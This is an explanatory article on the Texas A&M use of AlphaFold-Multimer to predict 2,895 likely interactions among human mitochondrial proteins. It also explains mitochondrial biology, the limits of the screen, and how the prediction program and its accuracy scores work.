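# The Texas A&amp;M AI prediction of interactions among human mitochondrial proteins

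## Mitochondrial proteins and the problem of unknown function

In 2026, biochemists at Texas A&M AgriLife Research used AlphaFold-Multimer, a Google DeepMind program that predicts how proteins fit together, to test 630,003 pairs of human mitochondrial proteins, and catalogued 2,895 likely interactions. Mitochondria are the compartments that supply most of a cell's usable energy. Biologists have a fairly complete list of the about 1,100 proteins in human mitochondria, but they do not know what many of them do. One way to find out is to learn which proteins bind to each other.

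### Proteins, mitochondria and how the one gets into the other

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. A gene sets the order of the residues, which largely determines the shape. The shape determines which molecules can bind to the protein's surface and which chemical reactions the protein can speed up. Many proteins work only as part of a protein complex, a group of chains, called subunits, that bind to one another and act as a unit.

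Mitochondria use oxygen to turn the energy in food into ATP, the molecule that powers most of the cell's work. They also help build other molecules, regulate calcium and carry out programmed cell death, as Nguyen and Li explain in *Regulation of cellular proteostasis via mitochondrial protein import* (2026). They descend from a bacterium that merged with another cell about two billion years ago, a history that Chen, Stefely and colleagues reconstruct in *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life* (2026). Mitochondria still carry a small genome of their own, which in humans encodes only 13 proteins.

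A mitochondrion has four compartments: the outer membrane, the intermembrane space, the inner membrane and the matrix. The outer membrane separates the mitochondrion from the cytosol, the fluid that fills the rest of the cell. The intermembrane space is the thin gap between the two membranes. The inner membrane folds inward into pockets called cristae, where *The mammalian protein MTCH1 can function as an insertase* (2025) places oxidative phosphorylation, the oxygen-consuming process that makes ATP. The inner membrane encloses the matrix, which holds the mitochondrial DNA and a large share of the metabolic enzymes. A protein wholly in the matrix can bind one in the intermembrane space only if the second protein extends through the inner membrane, so comparing two proteins' compartments is a rough first check on whether they could interact.

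Genes in the cell's nucleus encode the remaining 99% or so of mitochondrial proteins. Ribosomes make these proteins in the cytosol, and helper proteins called chaperones keep them soluble and largely unfolded until they reach the mitochondrion. Nearly all of them enter through the TOM complex, a gate in the outer membrane. Signals in the protein's sequence determine what happens next. According to Nguyen and Li, about 60% of imported proteins begin with a targeting peptide that an enzyme later cuts off. *A protein-specific priority code in presequences determines the efficiency of mitochondrial protein import* (2025) describes this peptide as forming a helix with one water-repelling face and one positively charged face.

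The TIM23 complex in the inner membrane takes in proteins that carry the targeting peptide. A motor powered by ATP pulls some of them into the matrix, where the cutting enzyme removes the peptide. The finished protein is therefore shorter than the one its gene encodes, which matters when running a structure predictor on gene-derived sequences. Other proteins take different routes. For example, the TIM22 complex inserts metabolite carriers into the inner membrane, and a separate pathway keeps certain proteins in the intermembrane space by helping them form internal bonds. Outer membrane proteins typically have no targeting peptide, so software that looks for one misses them.

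### Counting the parts

That is one reason why searching the genome was not enough to list the mitochondrial proteome, the full set of proteins found in mitochondria. The usual human list is MitoCarta, from the Broad Institute, and *MitoCarta3.0* (Rath, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) describes how it was compiled. The first version, in 2008, combined seven kinds of evidence. For the most direct, the compilers took mitochondria from 14 mouse tissues and used mass spectrometry, which identifies proteins from the masses of their fragments. They also looked for a targeting peptide, for protein domains typical of mitochondria, and for resemblance to mitochondrial proteins in yeast or to proteins of *Rickettsia prowazekii*, a living relative of the ancestral bacterium. The last two kinds were whether a gene's activity tracks that of known mitochondrial genes across tissues and whether it rises when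 cells make more mitochondria. The compilers measured how well each kind of evidence separated known mitochondrial proteins from known non-mitochondrial ones, weighted it accordingly, and combined everything into one score per gene.

Version 2.0, in 2015, listed 1,158 genes, using a threshold at which the compilers expected about 5% of the entries to be wrong. For version 3.0 they reviewed the candidates by hand, removed 100 genes and added 78, leaving 1,136. One of the removals, LONP2, had scored well mainly because it resembles a mitochondrial relative, but the evidence indicated that it belongs in peroxisomes, a different compartment of the cell. Other removals were probably contaminants that cling to mitochondria during purification. The additions include PIGBOS, which is only 54 residues long, and IRG1, which immune cells called macrophages produce when activated. A survey of whole tissues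 easily misses a protein like IRG1. Rath and colleagues placed 525 of the proteins in the matrix, 359 in the inner membrane, 112 in the outer membrane and 53 in the intermembrane space. They could not place most of the rest precisely.

Chen and colleagues still used this list as their human reference in October 2026, but it is not settled which proteins belong on it. *Quantitative high-confidence human mitochondrial proteome and its dynamics in cellular context* (2021) arrived at a similar total, more than 1,100, while *Orchestrating mitochondrial protein import* (2026) gives about 1,400. In *MitoAtlas*, Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026) assigned compartments to 160 mitochondrial proteins that MitoCarta3.0 lacks. The length of the list strongly affects the size of a pairwise screen, because N proteins form N(N − 1)/2 distinct pairs. For 1,136 proteins, that is 644,680 pairs, slightly more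 than the Texas A&M team tested. A screen based on the list also cannot identify partners for a protein missing from it.

### How many have no known function

Biologists can know that a protein is in the mitochondria without knowing what it does. Rath and colleagues also sorted their proteins into 149 pathways, but could not assign 101 of them, about 9%, to any. Rensvold, Shishkova and colleagues (2022), in *Defining mitochondrial protein functions through deep multi-omic profiling*, put the number of "poorly or entirely uncharacterized" mitochondrial proteins in the hundreds. Both counts can be right, because a protein may belong to a known pathway while its role there is unknown, and biologists know something about many poorly characterized proteins.

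Newer counts exist for whole organisms, and they also depend on the definition used. *PomBase in 2026* describes a fission yeast database that treats a gene as unknown if curators have not linked it to any broad biological process. By that rule, 616 of 5,058 protein-coding genes, or 12%, were unknown in December 2025. *The 2025 Report on the Human Proteome from the HUPO Human Proteome Project* (2026), by contrast, put only 5,562 of 19,435 human proteins, or 29%, in its top category of evidence for function. For human mitochondria, the best available estimates of the number of proteins with unknown function range from around a hundred to several hundred, and the lower figure dates from 2020.

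Resemblance to other proteins does not always reveal what a mitochondrial protein does. Chen and colleagues found that more than 86% of human mitochondrial proteins contain a domain catalogued in Pfam, a database of protein families. But Percudani and De Rito (2025) point out in *Predicting Protein Function in the AI and Big Data Era* that many domain families have no member whose function is known.

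### Why a partner is a clue

Percudani and De Rito also note that the structure of an uncharacterized protein on its own only occasionally reveals its function. The structure of a complex is often more useful because it links the unknown protein to a process that biologists already understand.

*Reduced Protein Import via TIM23 SORT Drives Disease Pathology in TIMM50-Associated Mitochondrial Disease* (2024) lists the human core of the TIM23 import complex as TIMM23, TIMM50 and either TIMM17A or TIMM17B. Much of what biologists know about each subunit's role comes from the yeast versions, which Nguyen and Li review. Tim50 binds an incoming protein's targeting peptide after the peptide has passed the outer membrane. Negatively charged residues on Tim17 attract the peptide's positive charges, and the protein begins to cross the inner membrane. Tim44 anchors the motor protein, mitochondrial Hsp70,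 on the matrix side. Another subunit, ROMO1 in humans, covers a cavity in the side of Tim17 and controls which proteins leave sideways into the membrane.

A biologist who knew only that ROMO1 binds TIMM17A would correctly guess that it is involved in protein import. But she could not tell from the binding alone whether ROMO1 pulls proteins into the matrix, lets them out sideways or holds the complex together. The complex's name is a poor guide too, because it comes from Tim23, while recent work in yeast suggests that Tim17 forms the path that proteins travel along.

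Interaction partners can sometimes help distinguish similar proteins. TIMM17A and TIMM17B have very similar structures, but complexes with TIMM17A preferentially contain the motor component DNAJC15, while those with TIMM17B preferentially contain DNAJC19. TIMM17A and DNAJC15 are short-lived, while TIMM17B and DNAJC19 are stable, which fits the idea that cells have one version of the import machinery to adjust under stress and another for routine import.

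PYURF, a protein that was uncharacterized until recently, is an example of this inference. Rensvold and colleagues disabled mitochondrial genes in human cells and measured thousands of proteins, fats and small molecules in the resulting cell lines. Cells without PYURF had low levels of coenzyme Q, a molecule that carries electrons during ATP production, and of parts of complex I, the large enzyme that passes electrons to coenzyme Q. It was not obvious why one protein would affect both, but interaction data suggested an explanation. Of 78 proteins the team had used as bait, only NDUFAF5 and COQ5 captured PYURF. NDUFAF5 helps to assemble complex I, COQ5 helps to make coenzyme Q, and the two belong to the same family of enzymes.

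The team then showed that purified PYURF binds NDUFAF5 directly, that each of four mutations in PYURF weakens the binding, and that NDUFAF5 disappears faster from cells that lack PYURF. They concluded that PYURF stabilizes enzymes in both pathways. PYURF's partners explained an earlier puzzling result from the knockout cells, so the team was in a much better position than if it had only a list of partners.

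### Where the clue misleads

Some proteins bind almost anything. Mitochondrial Hsp70, for example, binds proteins with targeting peptides as they emerge into the matrix, so if a protein of unknown function binds Hsp70, that may reveal only how it entered the matrix.

Reported partners can also be hard to reconcile. According to *Microproteins in Metabolism* (2025), different groups have found mitoregulin, a 56-residue protein, in the outer membrane and in the inner membrane, with partners in both and others facing the matrix. Animals and cells without it have shown equally mixed effects, from impaired fat burning to disrupted calcium handling. It is hard to see how mitoregulin could bind all of those partners directly in the same place, and a biologist would infer a different function depending on which report they trusted.

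Even a true association may reveal only part of what a protein does. The human protein MCUR1 is named for its effect on the calcium uniporter, a channel that lets calcium into mitochondria. But *Yeast homologs of human MCUR1 regulate mitochondrial proline metabolism* (2020) reports that its two relatives in baker's yeast regulate the metabolism of the amino acid proline. Percudani and De Rito point out that guilt by association is a logical fallacy, and that proteins may associate for reasons unrelated to the function someone has in mind.

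### Four meanings of "interaction"

Some of the confusion arises because biologists use the word "interaction" for at least four different relations. The strictest is direct binding, where residues of one protein touch residues of another. PYURF and NDUFAF5 meet this standard because the purified proteins bound to each other with no third protein present to bridge them. AlphaFold-Multimer is also meant to predict direct binding, since its output is a structure in which the chains either touch or do not.

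Proteins in the same complex need not touch each other. TIMM50 and GRPEL1 both belong to the import machinery, but TIMM50 takes up targeting peptides on the outer side of the inner membrane, while GRPEL1 assists the motor in the matrix. Membership can also be brief. *Mitochondrial complexome reveals quality-control pathways of protein import* (2023) describes a spectrum from stable complexes to intermediates that exist only during assembly.

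Proximity means that two proteins are near each other in the cell. Kang and colleagues attached enzymes to chosen proteins to tag whatever was nearby, mostly within about 10 nanometers. A typical protein is only a few nanometers across, so the enzyme can tag a neighbor that never touches the chosen protein. Rath and colleagues compared their compartment assignments with another group's proximity map and found that 69% of the map's 11,569 protein pairs shared a compartment and 28% were in neighboring ones.

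Proteins can be functionally associated without physical contact. Cells that lack the enzyme ALDH18A1 run short of proline, which the enzyme helps make. Rensvold and colleagues found a similar shortage in cells that lack another enzyme, NADK2. The two enzymes support the same pathway whether or not they bind each other. Researchers also infer functional associations from genomes, for instance when two genes are adjacent in many bacteria or when species tend to keep or lose both together.

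Proteins that bind directly are close together while bound, but proteins linked by one of the looser relations don't necessarily bind directly. Laboratory methods differ in which relation they detect, so two maps of the same proteins can differ without either being wrong.

### The link to disease

Rath and colleagues count about 400 mitochondrial genes, some in the nucleus and some in the mitochondrion's own DNA, in which mutations can cause inherited disease. According to the Texas A&M news release, mutations in nearly 30% of mitochondrial proteins are linked to human disease. Four hundred out of 1,136 would be 35%, but the two counts may not cover the same genes, and some genes in mitochondrial DNA encode RNA rather than protein. TIMM50, from the core of the import complex, is one of the proteins linked to a known disease.

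Many patients have no such answer. Rensvold and colleagues wrote in 2022 that about 40% of mitochondrial disorders remained unresolved. Sequencing may find a damaged gene, but it is hard to connect the damage to the symptoms if nobody knows what the gene's protein does. The same team described a child with severe metabolic acidosis, poor muscle tone and delayed development, who had inherited a faulty copy of PYURF from each parent. Because they knew what PYURF binds, they could test whether the variant affected that binding. The altered protein bound NDUFAF5 much more weakly, and cells that the team engineered to carry the variant lost proteins from both the complex I and the coenzyme Q pathways. The child had died and the team had no cells from the patient, so they did not call the variant's role proven.

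## What the Texas A&amp;M team did and reported

Rensvold and colleagues found PYURF's partners in the laboratory. Abhinav Swaminathan and Vishal Gohil, the biochemists behind the Texas A&M screen, started with computer predictions and tested some of them in cells.

### From a copper trial to every pair

Gohil is a professor of biochemistry at Texas A&M and a scientist at AgriLife Research, the university system's research agency for agriculture and the life sciences. According to a 2024 Texas A&M AgriLife profile, his lab uses yeast, zebrafish, mice and human cell lines to study the proteins and fats that mitochondria need to produce energy. He is best known for research on how copper reaches the mitochondrial enzymes that need it.

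The project began with a trial of AlphaFold-Multimer on proteins in the copper pathway nearly three years before the results came out, which puts it around the winter of 2023–24. Copper was a sensible place to start because the lab had studied the pathway for years and was well placed to judge whether the predicted partners made sense. The team then extended the method to all pairs in its set of mitochondrial proteins.

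The lab also continued its conventional work on copper, and one of those studies is easy to confuse with the screen. Texas A&M AgriLife's *New insight into how cells manage copper could guide treatments* (2026) covers a June 2026 paper in which Gohil, Mohammad Zulkifli and others showed that the protein SLC25A3 moves copper out of the matrix. They found this by deleting its gene in heart cells and then delivering copper to the matrix with a drug. Earlier research had implicated SLC25A3 in copper transport but had not established the direction. A list of the protein's binding partners would probably not have established it either.

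*Nature Communications* published the team's article, "The predicted interactome of the human mitochondrial proteome", on August 25, 2026, and the university issued a news release in early November. The results given here come from the release, which does not state the score a pair needed to count as a likely interaction (the cut-off), the estimated share of predicted interactions that are real (the precision), or the number of confirmed pairs. The release therefore shows how many pairs the team selected but not how many of those are likely to be correct.

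### The numbers

The team tested 630,003 pairs. This is the number of distinct pairs among 1,123 proteins (1,123 × 1,122 / 2), but also the number among 1,122 proteins if each is also paired with itself (1,122 × 1,123 / 2). Whether the team tested self-pairs therefore cannot be determined from the total alone. If it did not, the screen could not detect proteins binding to copies of themselves, as many do.

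If the team started from the 1,136 proteins in MitoCarta3.0, it left out 13 or 14 of them. Mitochondrial DNA encodes 13 proteins, so the team may have tested only proteins encoded by nuclear genes. That would be a notable gap, because all 13 belong to the machinery that makes ATP. But the match could be a coincidence, and the team might instead have used a different list or dropped a few proteins that were too long to model, for example.

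The 2,895 likely interactions make up 0.46% of the pairs, or about 1 in 218. Each interaction involves two proteins, so the average protein has about five predicted partners (2 × 2,895 / 1,123 ≈ 5.2), though the number probably varies widely between proteins.

More than half of the likely interactions, or at least 1,448, were previously unreported. These are the most interesting part of the catalogue and the hardest to judge, because each could be a discovery or an error. The other pairs have some independent support, though not always for direct binding.

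The team also identified the first probable partners for 85 uncharacterized proteins, about 7.6% of the proteins in the screen. Estimates of the number of uncharacterized mitochondrial proteins vary so widely that the 85 could be most of them or a fairly small share. A biologist studying one of these proteins now has a shortlist to test instead of what might have been more than a thousand candidates, but she has little earlier evidence to check the prediction against.

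### How much computing a screen like this takes

The release lists Texas A&M's High Performance Research Computing group among the study's supporters, but it names no computing cluster and gives no computing time. The group's training material gives a rough idea of the scale. Dickens (2025), in *ACES*, reports a test of AlphaFold-Multimer on one pair of proteins, run on the university cluster of the same name. Searching databases for related sequences took about three hours on ordinary processors (CPUs), and predicting the structure then took ten minutes on a graphics processor (GPU).

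Running the CPU step separately for all 630,003 pairs would take about 216 years if the jobs ran one after another. But the search for a protein's relatives does not depend on its partner, so a team can search once per protein and reuse the results. At an hour and a half each, 1,123 searches run one after another would take about 70 days.

The structure predictions would take more computing time, because each pair needs its own. At ten minutes each, they would take about 105,000 hours, or 12 years, on a single GPU. AlphaFold can use only one GPU per run, but a cluster can work on many pairs at once because no prediction depends on another. Dickens shows ACES with 28 H100s, a powerful type of GPU. If all of them ran constantly, the predictions would take about five months.

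These numbers are illustrative, and the team's could be very different. Longer proteins take more time and memory, while making fewer predictions per pair saves time. The estimate suggests that a university lab with access to a good cluster could run such a screen, though it would be a substantial job.

The project's timing may explain why the team did not use AlphaFold 3, a newer version released in 2024. According to Dickens, academic researchers could run 20 jobs a day on DeepMind's public AlphaFold 3 server. At that rate, the screen would have taken 86 years. DeepMind also released the code in 2024, but ACES did not offer the program until 2025, when the project was already well under way.

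### A borrowed tool

Evans, O'Neill and colleagues at DeepMind built the AI, although the news could give the impression that Texas A&M did. They describe its development in *Protein complex prediction with AlphaFold-Multimer* (2021). They trained the program on experimentally determined protein structures released by the end of April 2018, and the main stage of training took about two weeks on 128 cores of Google's specialized AI chips. The university's press release gives the program's year as 2022, but DeepMind's paper appeared in October 2021, and *AlphaFold two years on* also says the program was released in 2021.

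DeepMind made the code and the trained models public, so other labs could use the program without training their own models. The models' original license did not allow commercial use. Google DeepMind's *Releases* lists a later switch to a license that does, and new versions of the models that produced fewer overlapping chains and were expected to be more accurate on large complexes.

The Texas A&M team applied AlphaFold-Multimer to nearly the whole mitochondrial proteome and followed up some of the results. DeepMind had trained the program for a different purpose. Evans and colleagues designed it for complexes "of known stoichiometry", meaning that the user already knows which chains belong to the complex and how many copies of each it contains. The program then predicts how the chains fit together. DeepMind therefore measured its accuracy on chains that touch each other in known structures.

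Most protein pairs in a screen do not bind, and the user does not know which ones do. AlphaFold-Multimer produces a structure even for pairs that do not bind, so the team needed a rule for deciding which structures to count as evidence of binding. DeepMind's accuracy figures do not show how often such a rule would accept a pair that never binds.

Other researchers had repurposed AlphaFold in this way before the Texas A&M team. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a screen of 8.3 million pairs of yeast proteins that combined AlphaFold with another structure predictor. That screen was much larger, but it covered yeast proteins in general, while the Texas A&M team concentrated on human mitochondrial proteins.

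### What the team checked in cells

The catalogue lists pairs of proteins that a computer program predicted would bind. Most of the new pairs may never have been tested in an experiment. The program works from protein sequences and known structures, and does not check whether both proteins are ever in the same compartment of a living cell at the same time.

The team spent about two years testing predictions in yeast and human cells, partly in collaboration with researchers at Washington University in St. Louis. According to the release, these experiments confirmed "several" of the predicted interactions. This is important evidence that the screen can find real interactions. Yeast is convenient for these tests because it is easy to grow and modify, and many human mitochondrial proteins have yeast relatives. To test a human protein without a yeast relative, researchers have to put it into yeast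 or work in human cells.

But "several" is a small part of 2,895, and even 20 confirmed pairs would be only 0.7% of the catalogue. Estimating a success rate would also require knowing how many predictions the team tested without confirming them, and how it chose which ones to test. Biologists usually start with the predictions that look strongest or most interesting. If this team did too, its success rate would probably be higher than the catalogue's overall rate. Testing a random sample of the 2,895 pairs would give a better estimate, although it would require laboratory work on proteins that nobody in the group was studying.

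The funding for the work is less clear than the computing support. Gohil's lab received a grant from the US National Institutes of Health in January 2024, around the time of the copper trial. Texas A&M AgriLife said the grant was to support his research on mitochondrial copper biology and medicine. It is unclear whether the grant also paid for the screen.

### MitoMatch

The team has put its predictions in a free database called MitoMatch, which could save other labs a lot of work. At ten minutes per pair, testing one protein against the 1,122 others would take nearly eight days on a single GPU, plus time to prepare the sequences and interpret the results. With MitoMatch, a lab can start with the candidates the team has already found.

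The database is probably most useful for choosing experiments like those Rensvold and colleagues ran on PYURF. A protein with no listed partner may still have one that the program missed or that was not among the proteins tested. Some proteins also bind only when a third is present, and a screen that models two proteins at a time can easily miss these interactions.

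## How AlphaFold-Multimer predicts a protein complex

AlphaFold-Multimer takes the amino acid sequences of two proteins and produces a three-dimensional model of both chains together. It relies heavily on evolutionary evidence rather than simulating the forces that hold the chains together. Versions of the two proteins from many species contain evidence of which residues touch, and a neural network trained on known structures converts that evidence into coordinates. PYURF and NDUFAF5, which bind each other in human mitochondria, are a convenient example.

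### Two sequences, two alignments

The program first searches for sequences related to each protein. Evans and colleagues searched UniProt, a public database of protein sequences, and allowed up to 50,000 matches per chain. The program lines up the matches under the human sequence to form a multiple sequence alignment, in which each row is one version of the protein and each column is one position in it. It builds separate alignments for PYURF and NDUFAF5.

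The program can also use known structures of similar proteins as templates. The 2021 version does this only for single chains. A template can therefore help predict the shape of NDUFAF5 but not where PYURF binds to it.

The number of rows matters a lot when it is small. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described the single-chain program on which AlphaFold-Multimer builds. That program's accuracy fell substantially when an alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, while going beyond about 100 helped only a little. Jumper, Evans and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape but can refine that shape without relying on the alignment much. Proteins that only a few species have are therefore likely to be among the hardest to predict.

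### How one protein's changes reveal another's

*Predicting protein-protein interactions in the human proteome* (Zhang, 2025) explains that residues where two proteins meet tend to change together over evolution, or coevolve, which preserves the interaction. Qian Cong of UT Southwestern says that if one of two interacting proteins mutates, the interaction fails until the other mutates too. Many mutations probably only weaken the binding, but the same reasoning applies.

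Here is an invented example, with five positions from each of two proteins. Each letter stands for an amino acid. K (lysine) has a positive charge and E (glutamate) a negative one.

| Species | Protein A | Protein B |
|---|---|---|
| Human | G L **K** S V | T **E** A F N |
| Mouse | G L **K** S I | T **E** A F N |
| Chicken | G L **E** S V | T **K** A F Q |
| Zebrafish | G M **E** S V | T **K** A F N |
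| Fruit fly | G L **K** T V | T **E** A F N |
| Yeast | G L **E** S I | T **K** A Y N |

Wherever the third position of protein A is K, the second position of protein B is E, and the other way around. K and E have opposite charges, which attract, so a likely explanation is that these two residues touch. The other changes, such as the M in zebrafish, aren't consistently matched by a change in the other protein.

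Shared ancestry can produce a similar pattern without any contact. Human and mouse may match because both inherited the same residues, so together they count for little more than one observation. The pattern in the table is stronger evidence of contact because, given how these species are related, the charges must have swapped at least twice. But six rows are far too few to rule out coincidence, and real correlations are much messier.

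Coevolution is a much stronger clue for some complexes than for others. Rodrigues (2026), in *CoEVFold suite*, used a fairly simple statistical method to look for it in 18 complexes of known structure, each made of different proteins. In seven of them, at least 80% of the top-ranked links between proteins were real contacts, while the share was lower in the other 11. AlphaFold-Multimer can do better than such methods partly because it combines coevolution with patterns from thousands of known structures.

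### Which rows belong together

The pattern in the table is visible only because each row contains both proteins from the same species. If the program put the human version of protein A next to the chicken version of protein B, K would be paired with K. Enough such mistakes would hide the pattern.

Pairing is easy if a species has one version of each protein, because the program can join the two sequences end to end. But genes often duplicate, and the copies can acquire different partners. NDUFAF5 belongs to the same enzyme family as COQ5, so a search for NDUFAF5's relatives may find both enzymes in one species, while a search for PYURF's relatives finds a single match. The program then has to choose which enzyme to put in the same row as PYURF.

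In bacteria, the genes of interacting proteins are often neighbors, which helps to pair their sequences correctly. Evans and colleagues initially paired bacterial sequences whose database numbers were close, using this as a rough stand-in for distance along the genome. Google DeepMind later removed the method because it did not improve accuracy on average. In eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi), such genes are mostly scattered across the genome, so gene position is much less useful for human proteins.

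For eukaryotes, the program ranks each species' candidates by similarity to the protein the user entered, and pairs candidates of equal rank. For example, it pairs the mouse sequence most like human NDUFAF5 with the mouse sequence most like human PYURF, then pairs the second most similar sequences, and continues until one list runs out. If a species has three candidates for one protein and one for the other, it contributes a single paired row.

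This should work well if the gene duplicated before the species diverged, because each copy will usually resemble its own human counterpart most. It is less reliable if the gene duplicated later in another species. Both copies may then be about equally similar to the human protein, so the choice between them is close to chance. Choosing the wrong copy could matter for proteins like TIMM17A and TIMM17B, which are very similar but prefer different partners.

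The program pairs rows the same way for proteins that never come into contact, so a paired row shows only that one species has a version of each protein.

### From alignment to structure

The alignments go into the main part of the network, the Evoformer, which works on two tables. One holds the aligned sequences. The other has a cell for every pair of residues, with numbers that represent how the two residues relate. For chains of 100 and 300 residues, the second table has 400 × 400 = 160,000 cells. The 60,000 cells that pair a residue in one chain with a residue in the other largely determine how the chains fit together.

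The Evoformer consists of 48 blocks that refine the two tables in turn. Each block compares pairs of columns in the alignment and adds each result to the pair table's cell for the corresponding two residues, so the table reflects which columns change together. The block also uses the pair table to adjust how it weighs different parts of the alignment.

Another step makes the distances consistent with each other. If residue 1 is close to residue 2, and residue 2 is close to residue 3, then residues 1 and 3 cannot be far apart. For such sets of three residues, the network uses two distances to correct the third. This is especially useful for a complex, because a few convincing contacts between the chains limit where all the other residues can be.

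Jumper and colleagues hid or altered random residues in the alignments and trained the network to restore them. Correlations between columns can help with this task, so training favored learning them, even though DeepMind did not write a formula for coevolution into the program.

The structure module then turns the pair table into coordinates. It treats each residue's backbone as a small rigid object that it can move and rotate. All the residues start at the same point, and the module moves them in several rounds until they form folded chains. The program then feeds its results back into the network and repeats the process, which improves accuracy. When Jumper and colleagues reconstructed the intermediate structures, they found that one protein took its final shape within the first few blocks, while a difficult coronavirus protein needed nearly the full depth of the network.

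Traditional docking programs start with two finished structures and try thousands of ways to put them together. AlphaFold-Multimer folds and positions both chains at once, so each chain can influence the other's shape. Evans and colleagues found evidence that this helps. For complexes of different proteins, AlphaFold-Multimer predicted individual chains more accurately than single-chain AlphaFold when given the whole complex, but less accurately when given only one chain.

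The program repeats the prediction with five trained models and ranks the resulting structures by a confidence score, which is mostly an estimate of how accurately the chains are placed relative to each other. Researchers usually use the top-ranked structure. The five models are closely related because DeepMind trained three models, chose the best one and finished its training five times with different random settings. If all five place PYURF at the same binding site, that is weaker evidence than the same result from five independently built programs.

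### What DeepMind changed

Before DeepMind adapted AlphaFold for complexes, other researchers had used the single-chain version on them. They ran two proteins as one chain by connecting them with a flexible, artificial stretch of residues or leaving a large gap in the residue numbering. This worked surprisingly often, although the input didn't directly indicate that there were two proteins. AlphaFold-Multimer labels each pair of residues to show whether they come from different chains and whether those chains have the same sequence.

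If a complex contains two copies of one protein, the order in which the program lists them does not matter. During training, however, a correct prediction could look wrong because its copies were in a different order from those in the real structure. Evans and colleagues therefore matched each predicted copy to a nearby copy in the real structure before measuring the error. They used this shortcut because the number of possible matches grows quickly, from two for two copies to 40,320 for eight.

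Memory also limited each training example to 384 residues. Single-chain AlphaFold trained on continuous stretches of a protein, but random stretches from two chains can easily miss the place where they touch. For complexes, DeepMind still used continuous stretches half the time. The rest of the time, it picked a random residue at an interface, the surface where two chains meet, and used the 384 residues closest to it.

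DeepMind also changed how it penalized errors during training. In single-chain AlphaFold, the penalty stopped growing once an error reached 10 ångströms (Å), or one nanometer. With that cap, moving a chain from 30 Å out of place to 20 Å would make little difference to the penalty. Evans and colleagues kept the cap within each chain but removed it between chains, so that training could correct even badly misplaced chains.

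The training structures came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined structures. The April 2018 cut-off left more than three years of newer structures for testing the program.

### How accurate the structures were

Evans and colleagues measured accuracy with DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 that compares a predicted interface with the real one. Basu and Wallner (2016), in *DockQ*, defined it as the average of three terms:

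DockQ = ⅓ × [F + 1 / (1 + (i / 1.5)²) + 1 / (1 + (L / 8.5)²)]

F is the share of the real contacts between the chains that the prediction reproduces, where a contact is a pair of residues with atoms within 5 Å of each other. The term i is the typical distance between matching backbone atoms when the predicted interface is laid over the real one. L is how far the smaller chain is out of place when the larger chain is lined up with its real position. Both distances are in ångströms, and the score falls as they grow.

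If a prediction reproduces 60% of the contacts, with i at 1.5 Å and L at 8.5 Å, the three terms are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and DockQ is their average, 0.53. A prediction with 30% of the contacts, i at 3 Å and L at 12 Å would score about 0.28.

Both would count as correct, because the threshold is 0.23. Scores from 0.49 indicate medium quality and scores from 0.80 high quality. Basu and Wallner chose these thresholds to reproduce the categories used in CAPRI, a long-running series of blind tests for docking programs. A "correct" structure may therefore put a protein in roughly the right place but get most of the contacts wrong. That may be enough to suggest that two proteins bind, but a biologist choosing which residue to mutate would want a more accurate structure.

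The scale is also uneven. According to *Improving peptide-protein docking with AlphaFold-Multimer using forced sampling*, moving a completely flipped peptide (a short protein chain) to roughly the right site can raise the score from 0.1 to 0.2. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 may require improvements smaller than an ångström. Mirabello and Wallner (2024) also note in *DockQ v2* that F does not penalize false contacts, so chains that overlap impossibly can score well on that term.

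DeepMind's main test used 4,433 complexes released after the training cut-off. Evans and colleagues took pairs of touching chains from these complexes and removed those too similar to the training structures. That left 1,321 interfaces between different proteins (heteromeric interfaces). In the first version of the preprint, from October 2021, AlphaFold-Multimer predicted 67% of them correctly and 23% with high accuracy. Single-chain AlphaFold, run on chains joined by an artificial linker, got about 42% right. In a later revision of the preprint, retrained AlphaFold-Multimer models predicted 70% correctly and 26% with high accuracy.

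The first version did slightly better on interfaces between identical chains, predicting 69% correctly and 34% with high accuracy. Evans and colleagues think this is because the alignment of a single protein already contains evolutionary information about both sides of the interface, so no pairing is necessary. They also noted that the program generally could not predict how antibodies bind.

In a smaller test on 17 pairs of different proteins, 14 of the first version's predictions scored at least 0.50 and the other three scored 0.06 or less. With so few pairs, this gap could be chance, but it suggests that the program often either finds the binding site or misses it completely.

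The program may be less accurate in a screen like the Texas A&M one than these results suggest, even for pairs that do bind. Evans and colleagues gave it every chain in each complex, up to eight, before scoring the pairs. A pairwise screen leaves out any third protein that helps hold the two in position.

The revision may explain the 2022 date in the university's news release, which DeepMind's later paper on AlphaFold 3 also gives for the preprint. The figures are for old models. An entry in the issue tracker for ChimeraX, a program for viewing molecules, dates a newer set, version 2.3.0, to December 2022. That was about a year before the Texas A&M project began, so the team probably had access to better models than those in DeepMind's original test.

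### AlphaFold 3

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaFold 3, which can model proteins together with DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions. This could be useful for mitochondrial proteins that carry copper or other metals. AlphaFold-Multimer models only the protein chains, although a good prediction may still leave a suitable gap for a metal. Jumper and colleagues show a zinc-binding site that single-chain AlphaFold predicted accurately without including the zinc.

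The new program processes alignments much less and performs most of its computation on the pair table. It also replaces the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts with randomly scattered atoms and gradually removes the randomness to produce a structure. Abramson and colleagues found that the program predicted protein complexes more accurately than AlphaFold-Multimer 2.3. Its accuracy still falls when alignments are shallow.

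AlphaFold 3's diffusion model also introduced a new kind of error. It can give a plausible-looking structure to parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. To reduce this, DeepMind added AlphaFold-Multimer predictions to the training data, because the older program usually predicts such regions as long, loose loops.

### A structure for every pair

AlphaFold-Multimer returns a structure even for proteins that do not bind, because no step in the process can reject a pair. The search finds related sequences for each protein whether or not the two proteins interact, and the structure module must give every residue a position, so it may well place non-binding chains in contact.

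Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold as trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. Two different proteins usually appear together there because experimenters found that they form a complex. The archive has no matching collection of protein pairs that experimenters mixed and found not to bind. DeepMind's focus on interfaces during training made sense for real complexes, but it did not teach the program to recognize pairs that do not form one.

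Even for a real complex, the predicted structure alone can be misleading. In one example from Evans and colleagues, the program folded both chains correctly but put them together wrongly, for a DockQ of 0.04. The predicted aligned error (PAE), the program's estimate of its error in placing one residue relative to another, was high between the chains, which indicated that their relative position was uncertain.

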